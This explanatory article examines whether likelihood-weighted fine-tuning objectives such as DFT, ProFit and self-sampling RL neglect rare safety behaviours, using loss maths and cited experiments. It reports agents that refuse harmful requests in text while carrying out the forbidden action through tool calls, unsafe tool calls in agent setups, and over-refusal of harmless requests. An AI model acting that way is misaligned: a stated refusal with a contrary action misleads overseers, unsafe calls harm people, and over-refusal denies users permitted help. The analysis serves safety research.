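# Do Likelihood-Weighted Training Objectives Neglect Rare but Safety-Critical Behaviours?

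## What is a likelihood-weighted objective, and what counts as rare?

A likelihood-weighted objective makes a language model learn more from responses to which it already gives high probability. Some methods do this directly, by multiplying the training loss by the model's own probability. Others do it indirectly, because the model writes its own training data and mostly writes what was already likely. Many behaviours that people want from a safe model are rare, either because the model gives them low probability or because they are seldom needed. Examples include a refusal in an odd setting and a check before an irreversible action. This kind of training may neglect such behaviours.

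### From probabilities to updates

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce a response, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, sets out. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

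π(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where p_t is the probability of token t given everything before it, and π stands for the model.

A single improbable token can make the whole product small. Suppose a model opens its answer to some request with "Sure" 98% of the time and "Sorry" 2% of the time, and after "Sorry" it almost always goes on to refuse. The refusal then has a probability of about 2%, almost entirely because "Sorry" is an unlikely first word. This figure is the sum over all wordings of a refusal, which matters more for behaviour than the probability of any exact wording, which is always low. Whether training teaches this model to refuse depends largely on how much it raises the probability of "Sorry" as the first word.

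Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a pretrained model and a set of example responses written by people or a stronger model. For each token of an example, the training program computes the log loss, −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gives that token, and adjusts the model to lower it. The loss is about 0.1 for a token at probability 0.9 and about 4.6 for a token at 0.01. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a very low probability on any target token produces a large loss.

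Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT*, changes ordinary SFT only by multiplying each token's log loss by the model's current probability of that token. It treats this multiplier as a constant that only scales the update, so a target token with probability 0.9 gets 90% of the update it would get under log loss, and one with probability 0.01 gets 1%. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) write DFT and several related methods as one weighted loss, −Σ m_t log p_t, in which only the weight m_t differs. Ordinary SFT sets m_t to 1 and DFT sets it to p_t. ProFit sets it to 1 for tokens above some probability threshold and to 0 for those below, so improbable targets contribute nothing to the loss.

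Rejection sampling changes the training data but not the loss. Developers sample several responses to each prompt from the model, keep those that pass a scoring model or an automatic checker, and fine-tune on them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the simplest version, which samples from the base model, filters the responses with a verifier, and applies standard log loss to those that pass. The filter can keep only responses that the model produced. Self-training usually repeats this cycle. In the version that *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes, the model generates solutions, a filter removes the bad ones, the model trains on the rest, and the updated model generates the next batch.

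Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own samples, or rollouts, but it uses the bad ones too. It raises the probability of rollouts that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) explains that GRPO, a widely used variant, samples several rollouts for one prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal. A good response with a probability of one in a thousand appears, on average, once in a thousand rollouts, and it can't be rewarded until it appears.

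An objective can also weight examples by a ratio of probabilities. Reinforcement learning systems often take several training steps on one batch of rollouts, so the model being trained comes to differ from the version that generated them. The usual correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. Qin and Springenberg applied this idea to SFT. Their loss, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports it, weights each example by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, and keeps the ratio between 0.2 and 1.8. Whether such a ratio favours likely responses depends on the denominator.

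| Method | What the model trains on | Where its own probability enters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with log loss | Example responses | Not as a weight: every target token counts as 1 |
| DFT | Example responses | Explicit loss factor: the token's current probability |
| ProFit | Example responses | Explicit loss factor: 1 above a probability threshold, 0 below |
| Importance-weighted SFT | Example responses | Ratio: current probability over a reference model's, within limits |
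| Rejection sampling | The model's own responses that pass a filter | Through sampling, in one round |
| Self-training | The model's own responses, usually filtered | Through sampling, often again in each round |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | The model's own rollouts, good and bad | Through sampling, and as a ratio when training reuses rollouts |

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give more exact terms for losses on fixed examples. They call an objective "prior-leaning" if most of its learning signal comes from tokens of medium to high probability, and "prior-averse" if most of it comes from improbable ones. Log loss, also called maximum-likelihood training, is prior-averse. Despite that name, it is the standard example of an objective that is *not* likelihood-weighted. The paper leaves the exact boundary between the two categories open because it may depend on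 the task, so the label is partly a matter of degree.

Sampling-based methods fit the broader definition on average, because over many draws a response's share of the training signal grows with its probability of being sampled. DFT gives every example of an improbable response a small weight, whereas rejection sampling gives such a response no weight in most batches and the full log loss when it is sampled and passes the filter.

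### Three kinds of rarity

People who discuss this problem use "rare" to describe prompts, responses and outcomes, and can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

A rare context is a kind of prompt or situation that seldom occurs in training or use, such as a harmful request in Yoruba or Khmer. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. A prompt's rarity does not by itself determine how the model will respond.

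An unlikely response is one that the model gives low probability in the context where someone wants it, even if the context itself is ordinary. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to free up disk space. The user would want it to list the files and ask before deleting anything, but 98 times in 100 it goes straight to the delete command.

A rare failure is a harmful response or outcome that occurs in a small share of runs. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents agents that refuse a harmful request in their text while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. For the Claude model in the study, the rate of this mismatch fell to 1.0% under system prompts that stressed safety. At that rate, a tester who tried twenty cases would see no failures about four times in five, but a million cases would produce about ten thousand failures.

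A small calculation shows how the three fit together. A model's overall failure rate is the sum, over contexts, of how often the context occurs times how probable a harmful response is in it. Take three imaginary models that all fail in about 0.5% of runs:

- Model A fails half the time in a context that makes up 1% of its use, and never elsewhere.
- Model B fails once in 200 runs, whatever the context.
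- Model C fails 99 times in 100 in a context that makes up 0.5% of its use, and never elsewhere.

An overall safety score does not distinguish models A, B and C, but a likelihood-weighted objective affects them very differently. If the choice between the safe and the harmful response depends on one token, DFT would keep nearly all of the signal for the safe token in model B, halve it in model A's bad context, and reduce it to a hundredth in model C's. Only model C has a safe response that is very unlikely. A developer who knows only that failures are rare therefore does not know whether likelihood weighting is involved.

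Real models show the same separation. Aziz and colleagues gave harmful prompts in 23 languages to three small open models, which refused 87.9% of the prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% of those in low-resource ones. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. These figures are shares of prompts refused under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so they are only a proxy for the probability of refusal on any one prompt. But they suggest that a refusal that is close to certain in English can be a minority response in Khmer.

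However, a rare language does not make refusal unlikely in every model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined models' non-harmful answers. For larger open models and closed ones, the most common kind was a genuine refusal in every language. Small models often failed to produce a usable answer. When asked to summarise harmful requests, the small models recovered 99.2% of the goals in English and between 10.0% and 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. A model that cannot understand a request may well need a different remedy from one that understands it and complies.

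Agent tasks are the other useful example. People now run models as agents every day, so the context is common, but the wanted response has become improbable in it. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat and in an agent setup with a role description, instructions for using tools, and a formatted list of the tools. The model refused 58% of the requests in chat and 3% as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) took requests that a model had already refused in chat and ran each of them again with tools switched on. Depending on the model, between 11% and 54% of those runs included an unsafe tool call.

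### Two views of a low probability

The case against likelihood weighting is that it can neglect the behaviours safety training is meant to teach. Developers teach a behaviour because the model does not yet show it reliably, so the wanted response may well start out improbable in the contexts that matter. A likelihood-weighted loss then gives examples of that response the least weight, and a method that learns from the model's own samples may never produce one. Training can also widen the gap through what Wang and colleagues call a self-reinforcing loop. Examples that match the model's existing preferences get large updates, become more probable and so gain still more weight, while the others fall further behind. Meanwhile, the average score rises because the neglected situation hardly counts towards it, so the model appears to developers to be improving.

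*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods that filter out, regenerate or down-weight improbable data often "suppress precisely the novel behaviors the base model has yet to learn". Its experiments cover mathematics, code and scientific questions. In safety, failing to learn a rare behaviour can do more harm. A model that never learns an unusual proof technique loses a few points on a test, whereas an agent that never learns to pause before wiping a database may cause serious damage the first time the situation arises.

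The opposing view is that log loss gives most low-probability targets more weight than they deserve. Li and colleagues point out that example responses can run to thousands of tokens and may be noisy, and that forcing a capable model to reproduce every token can hurt its ability to generalise. Wu and colleagues argue that log loss, seen as a kind of reinforcement learning, gives larger rewards for less probable targets, which pushes the model to memorise oddities. They present DFT as the reverse of focal loss, an older method that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, because they think the main danger used to be underfitting and is now overfitting.

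Training can also make a model lose abilities it already has. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, describe "confident conflicts", in which the model gives one token a very high probability but the training example contains another. In their example, the model would write "ball" where the label is "truncated icosahedron". Fitting such a target takes a large change to the model, which can overwrite other abilities, including safety. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can erode safety behaviour a model learned earlier, and that adding many safety examples to compensate can lead the model to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). If a model already refuses when it should, its refusals are among its likely responses, so an objective that favours likely responses might protect them.

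The disagreement is mostly about what a low probability means, which can't be determined from the probability alone. Diao and colleagues accept that an improbable token may be valid knowledge the model lacks or a target that does damage. They therefore also use entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's prediction is, and down-weight targets where the model is sure of something else. That may work for rare topics such as truncated icosahedra. But if an agent is all but certain to make a harmful tool call, a training example in which it refuses will also combine a low-probability target with a low-entropy prediction. Probability and entropy therefore can't distinguish that refusal from a labelling error where the model is confident of the right answer.

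## How much more slowly is an unlikely response learned?

The probability a model gives a target response determines how strongly each loss pushes the model towards it. For a response that starts at probability p, training time grows roughly with log(1/p) under log loss and with 1/p under DFT. When training examples contradict one another, the two losses also lead to different solutions, however long training continues.

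### The size of the push

Li and colleagues compare losses within one family:

loss = (1 − p^a)/a,

where p is the probability of the target token and a sets the shape of the loss. As a approaches 0, the formula becomes log loss, −log p. At a = 1 it is simply 1 − p.

A model does not set p directly. It computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a small change in p, the loss falls by p^(a−1) times that change. For a small change in the target's logit, p rises by p(1 − p) times that change. Multiplying the two gives the size of the gradient on the target's logit:

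p^(a−1) × p(1 − p) = p^a(1 − p).

Under log loss, the push on the target token's logit is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when the target is very unlikely. For a = 1 it is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If a training example refuses with the word "Sorry" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the push on its logit is 0.99 under log loss and 0.0099 under a = 1. For a token at 0.9, the two are almost the same, at 0.1 and 0.09, so the losses differ mainly on unlikely tokens. In general, the peak is at p = a/(1 + a), so increasing a moves the strongest push towards tokens the model already predicts with high probability.

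The same calculation works for any loss that multiplies log loss by a weight, since the push is then the weight times 1 − p. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weight that follows a bell curve over the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. At the paper's settings, a target with a probability of 1% gets a weight below one trillionth when one other token has the remaining 99%, far less than the 1% weight DFT gives it.

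### Why DFT resembles reinforcement learning

DFT has the same gradient as the a = 1 loss, which is 1 − p. The slope of log loss with respect to p is −1/p, and multiplying it by p gives −1, the slope of 1 − p. The gradients match only because DFT treats the multiplier as a constant. If the training program differentiated −p log p in full, the slope would be positive for p below about 0.37, so training would make unlikely targets even less likely.

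If a model samples a response and earns a reward of 1 when it matches the target and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is p, so maximising expected reward is the same as minimising 1 − p. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, prove this for models that reason before answering, where p is the probability of the right answer summed over all possible chains of reasoning. Wu and colleagues reach the same connection by rewriting SFT as learning from the model's own samples. This requires a weight of 1/p on each sample that matches the target, because matches occur with probability p, and DFT cancels that weight.

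The equivalence holds only on average, because a finite batch of samples may not contain the target. It also changes depending on whether p is the probability of a whole response or of a single token. Wu and colleagues first derive a version of DFT that weights the whole response by its probability, then weight each token separately because the first version can be numerically unstable.

Suppose a refusal starts with "Sorry" at probability 0.02 and continues with 50 tokens at 0.9 each. The whole response has a probability of about 0.0001, so training on expected reward shrinks the gradient on every token's logit to about a ten-thousandth of its size under log loss. Token-level DFT multiplies the gradient by 0.02 for "Sorry" and by 0.9 for the other tokens. The total gradient is therefore much larger than under expected reward, but little of it goes to "Sorry", the token the model most needs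 to learn. "Sorry" accounts for about 16% of the total under log loss and 0.4% under DFT.

An unlikely response is learned even more slowly if other responses also earn a reward. The push on the target's logit is then its probability p times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose an agent nearly always deletes files at once, and asking first earns 1 while deleting earns 0.9. The push towards asking is about a tenth of what it would be if deleting earned nothing. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) simulates a choice between a best option, a slightly worse one that the model strongly prefers at first, and a worthless one. As the difference in reward between the top two shrank, policy gradient (the basic reinforcement learning update) took more than proportionally longer to switch to the best option.

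### Learning time for a single response

The effect on training time is easiest to see in a model with one logit z and two possible responses, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Assume gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, at unit rate, so that z rises at a speed equal to the push. Then

dp/dt = p^(1+a) × (1 − p)².

Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to 0.5 gives the time needed:

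- Log loss: ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) + 2 − 1/(1 − p₀)
- a = 1: 1/p₀ + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 1/(1 − p₀)

| Starting probability | Log loss | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (DFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 20.8 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 64 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 201 | 10,017 |

The time units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter. Making the response ten times less likely adds about 2.3 units to the learning time under log loss, but multiplies it by nearly ten under a = 1. While p is small, it grows exponentially under log loss, doubling about every 0.7 units. Under a = 1 the growth rate is itself proportional to p, so nearly all the time passes while p is very small. Half of the 10,017 units pass while p rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002. By the time log loss has raised the response's probability to 50%, the a = 1 loss has raised it from 0.01% to only about 0.01001%. A developer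 who tested the model then would probably conclude that the example had no effect.

A higher learning rate would fix this if the dataset held only that example. In a mixed dataset, a rate a thousand times higher would also apply to examples at p = 0.5. Under a = 1, these already get half the push that log loss gives, so the higher rate would push them 500 times as hard as log loss does at the original rate. Lin and Ie also point out that no single learning rate can reproduce a weight that differs between examples.

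A rare context slows learning by the same factor under both losses. If the example makes up 1% of the training data and the rest of the data has no influence on it, learning takes a hundred times as long, or about 1,000 units for log loss and a million for a = 1. The time is so much longer for a = 1 because the response is unlikely.

The scaling also holds for models with more than one logit. Lin and Ie prove that the time is at least of order (1/p₀)^a/a for any differentiable model in which small parameter changes have a bounded effect on the target's log probability. For log loss, the corresponding bound is log(1/p₀). *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) has a related result for objectives that are linear in the model's probabilities, such as expected reward. It constructs a case in which gradient ascent stays in a poor region for a number of steps proportional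 to the number of available actions. If a model starts with K equally likely actions, each has probability p = 1/K, so the number of steps again scales as 1/p.

Lin and Ie also tested the prediction on real models. They trained Qwen 3 0.6B on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, without describing the task or the answer format. In the first batch, the estimated probability of the exact answer was at most one in a hundred million for every prompt. Their method samples chains of reasoning and computes the probability of the right answer after each, so it gets a gradient even if the model never writes that answer. With a at 0.5 or above, accuracy stayed at zero. With a = 0.25 it reached 30.5%, and with log loss 21.9%. On the larger Qwen 3 8B, a = 0.25 failed too, while a = 0.15 worked. Since every run had some gradient, the failures suggest that the gradient was too small, not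 that successful samples were missing. Log loss also learned despite the low starting probabilities, but Lin and Ie suggest that its stronger weighting made the gradient estimates less accurate and made the model fit errors in the labels faster.

### When the examples disagree

If every example in a context shows the same response, each loss in the family is lowest at p = 1, so training with a slow loss takes longer but will still get there. Conflicting examples change where the minimum is.

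Suppose the model cannot tell certain contexts apart, and a share q of the examples in them show a refusal while the rest comply. The pushes in the two directions balance when

q × p^(a−1) = (1 − q) × (1 − p)^(a−1),

which, for a below 1, gives

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(1−a)).

If q = 0.02, the odds of a refusal among the examples are 1 to 49. Log loss reproduces those odds and settles at p = 2%. With a = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the odds become 1 to 2,401 and refusals settle at about 0.04%. At a = 1 the average loss is a straight line in p and lowest at p = 0, so the optimum is never to refuse, even if 49% of the examples are refusals. With a = 0.5, more training makes the problem worse, because a model that starts out refusing 10% of the time will drift down towards 0.04%.

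*A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the same family with a different parameter and shows that only log loss recovers the true shares. Its version also allows negative a, which gives minority responses more than their true share. At a = −1, the example's odds become 1 to 7, and the model refuses 12.5% of the time.

A behaviour shown in 2% of examples is still unreliable after training with log loss. When responses are sampled, a model with a 2% chance of refusing refuses nearly fifty times as often as one with a 0.04% chance, but under greedy decoding neither model refuses.

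With more than two responses, each one's share is raised to the power 1/(1 − a) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The formula treats different wordings of one behaviour as separate, competing responses. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* that a word such as "essentially" can have a low probability just because "basically" would do as well. The opening word of a refusal can have a low probability for the same reason. Suppose 60% of examples are refusals, divided equally between three opening words, and the other 40% open with "Sure". The refusals' combined share falls to about 43% at a = 0.5 and to zero at a = 1, where "Sure" takes the whole share.

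Suppressing minority responses is useful when they are wrong. Lin and Ie replaced the answers in 20% of the FinQA training examples with answers to other questions. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% under log loss, but only from 30.5% to 29.6% with a = 0.25. Because the questions differ, a model could in principle memorise each false answer separately, so the smaller drop partly reflects that a = 0.25 slows the learning of unlikely answers, whether right or wrong. These were mostly single training runs.

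### Help and interference from common cases

The one-logit calculation leaves out shared parameters. In a real network, training on common cases also changes what the model does in rare ones, and this effect can matter more than the choice of loss.

If every change to the refusal logit in a common context carries over fully to a rare one, training that raises refusal from 50% to 99% in the common context multiplies the odds of refusal by 99 in both. Refusal in the rare context then rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and the time still needed under a = 1 falls from 10,017 units to about 110, although the model has learned nothing from the rare example itself. If the common context instead calls for compliance and its refusal rate falls from 50% to 1%, a refusal rate of 1% in the rare context drops to about 0.01%. The time needed then rises from 108 units to about 9,800 under a = 1, but only from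 5.6 to 10.2 under log loss.

This can make slow learning hard to distinguish from a different end point. Early in training, a model may treat a harmful request in an unusual setting like the harmless requests it resembles, so its refusals become less likely. It may later learn to distinguish the two, but under a = 1 it then has to raise the probability of refusal from a much lower level. If training stops before it does, the model will appear to have settled permanently on the majority response.

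Lin and Ie prove that when a model trains on many examples, interference between them cannot speed up learning beyond a limit set by the easiest example's starting probability. If a model already refuses common harmful requests, that limit gives no reason to expect slow learning on rare ones. Without easy examples, the delay can persist even in a network with shared parameters. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* trained a small image classifier towards wrong digits for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then rewarded correct answers for another 10,000. With ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose steadily with the number of steps spent training towards wrong digits.

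The optimiser also affects how slowly an unlikely response is learned. Adam, a standard choice, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. With one example and one logit, this would remove most of the gap between the losses, because Adam would divide a small gradient by a similarly small number. In a mixed batch, however, the more likely examples largely determine that number. Lin and Ie point out that Adam rescales parameters, not individual examples, so an unlikely target keeps its small relative weight.

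### Which loss reduces risk faster

The a = 1 loss can sometimes do better than log loss, even though log loss learns every unlikely target faster. Li and colleagues give a theorem about this that agrees with the pattern in their experiments. They define risk so that it falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the *true* token, which may differ from the token in the training example. They then compare how fast each loss reduces risk at the very start of training.

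At the weak end, where the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, log loss reduces risk at least as fast as 1 − p. At the strong end, 1 − p reduces risk at least as fast as log loss. There, the true token and the training token have a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. The proof also assumes that each context has exactly one true token and one training token, and that the model's features are scaled so that none dominates.

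The reversal, in which the a = 1 loss does better than log loss, occurs only if the share of wrong labels passes a threshold that depends on the model and the data. When a label is right, both losses move the model in the same direction, but the gradient of log loss is larger by a factor of 1/p, so log loss reduces risk faster however capable the model is. Training on a wrong label usually makes a strong model less likely to give the true token, and the larger gradient then does more harm.

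The full theorem has a further condition that the paper's main example does not meet. It concerns p times the difference between the two losses' slopes, which equals 1 − p when the losses are log loss and 1 − p. The largest value for tokens with p below 0.55 must be less than ten times the smallest value for tokens with p between 0.55 and 0.95. In this example, the largest value is close to 1 and the smallest is 0.05, a ratio of about twenty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the conclusion may still hold for this pair, though the theorem does not prove it.

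An agent might give a correct refusal a probability of 0.0001 and a harmful tool call nearly all the rest. Neither end describes this agent, because its predictions are far from uniform and it is confident in the wrong response. But for this example alone, the comparison for correct labels still applies, so log loss initially raises the probability of refusal 10,000 times as fast as DFT.

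## What happens when fine-tuning weights tokens by the model's own probability?

Weighting each token's loss by the model's own probability improves mathematics scores for models that already know a lot of mathematics. On material a model has barely seen, it does worse than ordinary SFT and can stop the model from learning the task at all. Most of the experiments measure capability in mathematics, code, medicine and puzzles, so they are relevant to safety mainly for what they show about unlikely targets in general.

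### DFT on mathematics

Wu and colleagues proposed DFT in August 2025 as a one-line change to SFT code. They fine-tuned five open models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems from NuminaMath-CoT, then tested them on five benchmarks with 16 sampled answers per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.25% before fine-tuning, 23.62% after SFT and 37.15% after DFT. DFT also beat SFT on the other four models, though the weakest, LLaMA-3.2-3B, averaged only 4.65% after DFT and 3.24% after SFT.

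SFT sometimes lowered scores on hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, fell from 6.68% to 2.48% after SFT but rose to 8.56% after DFT. On the 1.5B version of the model, DFT took only 10 to 20 training steps to pass SFT's best score. This speed is compatible with DFT learning unlikely responses slowly, because these models already assign high probability to most tokens of a worked solution, and DFT keeps most of the signal from those tokens.

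Other groups have had mixed results with DFT. Diao and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions and trained them on 19,000 correct solutions from a much larger model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 43.8% to 66.5% with SFT but only to 55.3% with DFT. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 68.3%, reached 69.4% with SFT and fell to 63.5% with DFT. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 general instruction examples. DFT beat SFT on three Qwen3 base models but trailed it on OLMo-2-7B and, by 22.4% to 26.7%, on Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues had found that DFT beat SFT on the same Llama model after training on far more mathematics, so which loss works better evidently depends on the data as well as the model.

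### Where the advantage reverses

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. They mainly compared log loss with the a = 1 loss, which has the same gradient as DFT. They expected the result to depend on the model's existing knowledge, which they estimated by the mean probability the model gave the target tokens before fine-tuning.

The comparison covered mathematics, medical reasoning, and puzzles built on "figfonts", in which keyboard characters form large letters. Li and colleagues treat the puzzles as absent from the pretraining data.

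| Task | Mean starting probability | Model | Before training | Log loss | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23% | 22.67% | 36.51% |
| Mathematics | 0.76 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91% | 6.49% | 10.56% |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89% | 47.23% | 45.89% |
| Puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00% | 35.20% | 0.00% |

In mathematics, the gain came from giving less weight to improbable tokens, whatever the exact formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.16% when trained with log loss on only the tokens with a probability of at least 0.2, slightly above its score with the a = 1 loss. On the 1.5B version, most of log loss's disadvantage came from the least likely 10% of tokens, and training on only the most likely 10% gave the best results. Because these models improved by training on tokens they would probably have produced anyway, they were probably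 becoming more consistent at what they could already do rather than learning much new mathematics.

Neither loss was clearly better in medicine. Their averages were within two points of each other on all four models, although individual benchmarks differed more. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the a = 1 loss was 13 points ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 10 points behind on one set of clinical questions.

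On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.20% of the time after training with log loss and never after training with a = 1. The other three models scored only 0.60% to 1.34% even with log loss, so only one model shows a large difference. A score for how closely Qwen2.5-7B's answers resembled the right ones is more informative, because it rose from 44.92 to 82.48 with log loss but fell to 10.15 with a = 1. If training with a = 1 had only been slow, the score would have stayed near 45. The drop fits Li and colleagues' explanation that the loss reinforces tokens to which the model already gives high probability, even when they are wrong. Within the loss family, a = 0.1 worked best on the puzzles, whereas mathematics scores improved until a was about 1 and then levelled off.

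Log loss also did better when Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions in low-resource languages. This result is the closest of these to a safety problem because refusals often fail in such languages, but the experiment did not test refusals. For general instruction-following, the better loss depended on model size. In head-to-head comparisons of Qwen2.5 models, log loss did better at 3B parameters, but a = 1 did better at 14B.

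Li and colleagues suggest that developers choose a loss partly by measuring the model's probabilities on examples of the task. The average of these probabilities could be badly misleading for a safety behaviour. The refusal in the earlier example, with "Sorry" at 0.02 followed by 50 tokens at 0.9, has a mean token probability of 0.88, which is higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's on mathematics. By that measure the model already performs the task well and a = 1 is the natural choice, although the model refuses only about 2% of the time. A developer would need to check the probability of the token where the safe and unsafe responses diverge.

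### Likely tokens become near-certain

Wang and colleagues traced the self-reinforcing loop in DFT by using it to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. They sorted the response tokens of 64 held-out examples into five equal groups by their probability before training, then tracked each group's median probability. The medians of the groups that started out likely soon approached 1, while those of the least likely groups fell towards 0. SFT produced a weaker version of the same split. Some of this is harmless, such as when a common word displaces a rare synonym. But if the token that begins a safe response starts in the bottom group, the same process could make that response less likely.

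Repeated sampling can reveal some of the loss. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy was 20.95%, but it solved 64.12% of problems at least once in 16 attempts (its Pass@16). DFT raised the average to 35.89% but cut Pass@16 to 53.86%, so the model became more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others within 16 attempts. Likelihood weighting can't be the whole cause, because SFT also cut Pass@16, to 55.52%, and on Qwen3-8B-Base SFT reduced it slightly more than DFT did.

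The narrowing may also limit later training. When Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy rose by 19.5 points for the SFT model and 3.3 points for the DFT model. The SFT model started with lower accuracy but finished with higher accuracy, 42.67% compared with 39.63%.

PriFT, the remedy Wang and colleagues proposed in June 2026, calculates token weights using a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. With the same formula as DFT but frozen probabilities, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average of 39.65% and a Pass@16 of 68.62%. The frozen copy breaks the self-reinforcing loop, but it doesn't give unlikely targets more weight. In the one-logit model, a response that starts at 1% would keep a weight of 0.01 throughout. Raising it to 50% would take about 560 units of time, compared with 5.6 under log loss and 108 under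 DFT, whose weight grows as the response becomes more likely.

Frozen weights can also limit how common a new behaviour becomes when examples conflict. Suppose 90% of the examples in some context show a refusal, the rest comply, and the model can't tell them apart. If it starts out refusing 1% of the time, frozen weights multiply the odds in the data by the model's starting odds:

9 × 1/99 = 1/11,

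so refusals settle at about 8%. Log loss would settle at 90%, and DFT would eventually approach 100%. Wang and colleagues themselves leave tasks with weaker support in the pretrained model to future research.

There is only weak evidence that a loss favouring likely responses preserves what a model already does. In Wang and colleagues' medical experiment, DFT moved the model's predictions much further from their starting point than SFT did. Diao and colleagues measured how much general ability declined after mathematics training, using tests of knowledge, instruction-following and Chinese comprehension. Scores fell less with DFT than with SFT on Qwen3-4B-Instruct (3.0 points against 4.6), but more on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (4.1 against 3.2) and GLM4-9B (8.4 against 6.0). Existing refusals may be affected differently.

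### Noise or missing knowledge?

An unlikely target token may be noise or something the model needs to learn, so the case for DFT depends partly on which is more common.

Liu and colleagues argue that most unlikely tokens are replaceable wording. They had Gemini 3 Pro label the tokens of example answers as "core" if they carried the reasoning and "trivial" if another wording would do, then measured each token's probability under Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most low-probability tokens were trivial. Training the same model with ProFit, which skips the improbable tokens, raised its average score to 52.33%, compared with 50.30% for DFT and 41.39% for SFT.

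Focal loss, the opposite treatment, did badly in Jia and colleagues' mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 5.95% with it, against 20.95% with SFT and 35.04% with DFT. TrimSFT, their own bell-curve weighting, gives less weight to both very easy and very hard tokens. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version that down-weighted only the hard tokens scored 64.30% on the MATH500 benchmark, while one that down-weighted only the easy tokens scored 40.92%. Most of the benefit evidently came from down-weighting the hard tokens.

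But even if most improbable tokens are trivial, a few may be essential. Liu and colleagues found that scores on GPQA dropped as they raised ProFit's threshold, probably because the names of rare entities fell below it. They say their assumption holds mainly for reasoning tasks.

Evidence from biomedical text supports the other side. In *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 256-token stretches of research articles. Biomedical entities such as genes or drugs made up 12.5% of improbable tokens that were scattered and 60.9% of those in long runs. In general chat and mathematics data, the share hardly differed between scattered tokens and runs. In biomedical text annotated by human experts, 11.2% of scattered improbable tokens and 63.8% of those in runs fell inside marked concepts.

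This difference affected training. On questions about how a chemical changes gene activity in cancer cells, a 70B model scored 0.40 before fine-tuning, 0.49 after DFT and 0.56 after SFT. Tang and colleagues' method reached 0.70. It compares each token's probability with the average for nearby tokens, so an improbable token keeps more weight if its neighbours are improbable too.

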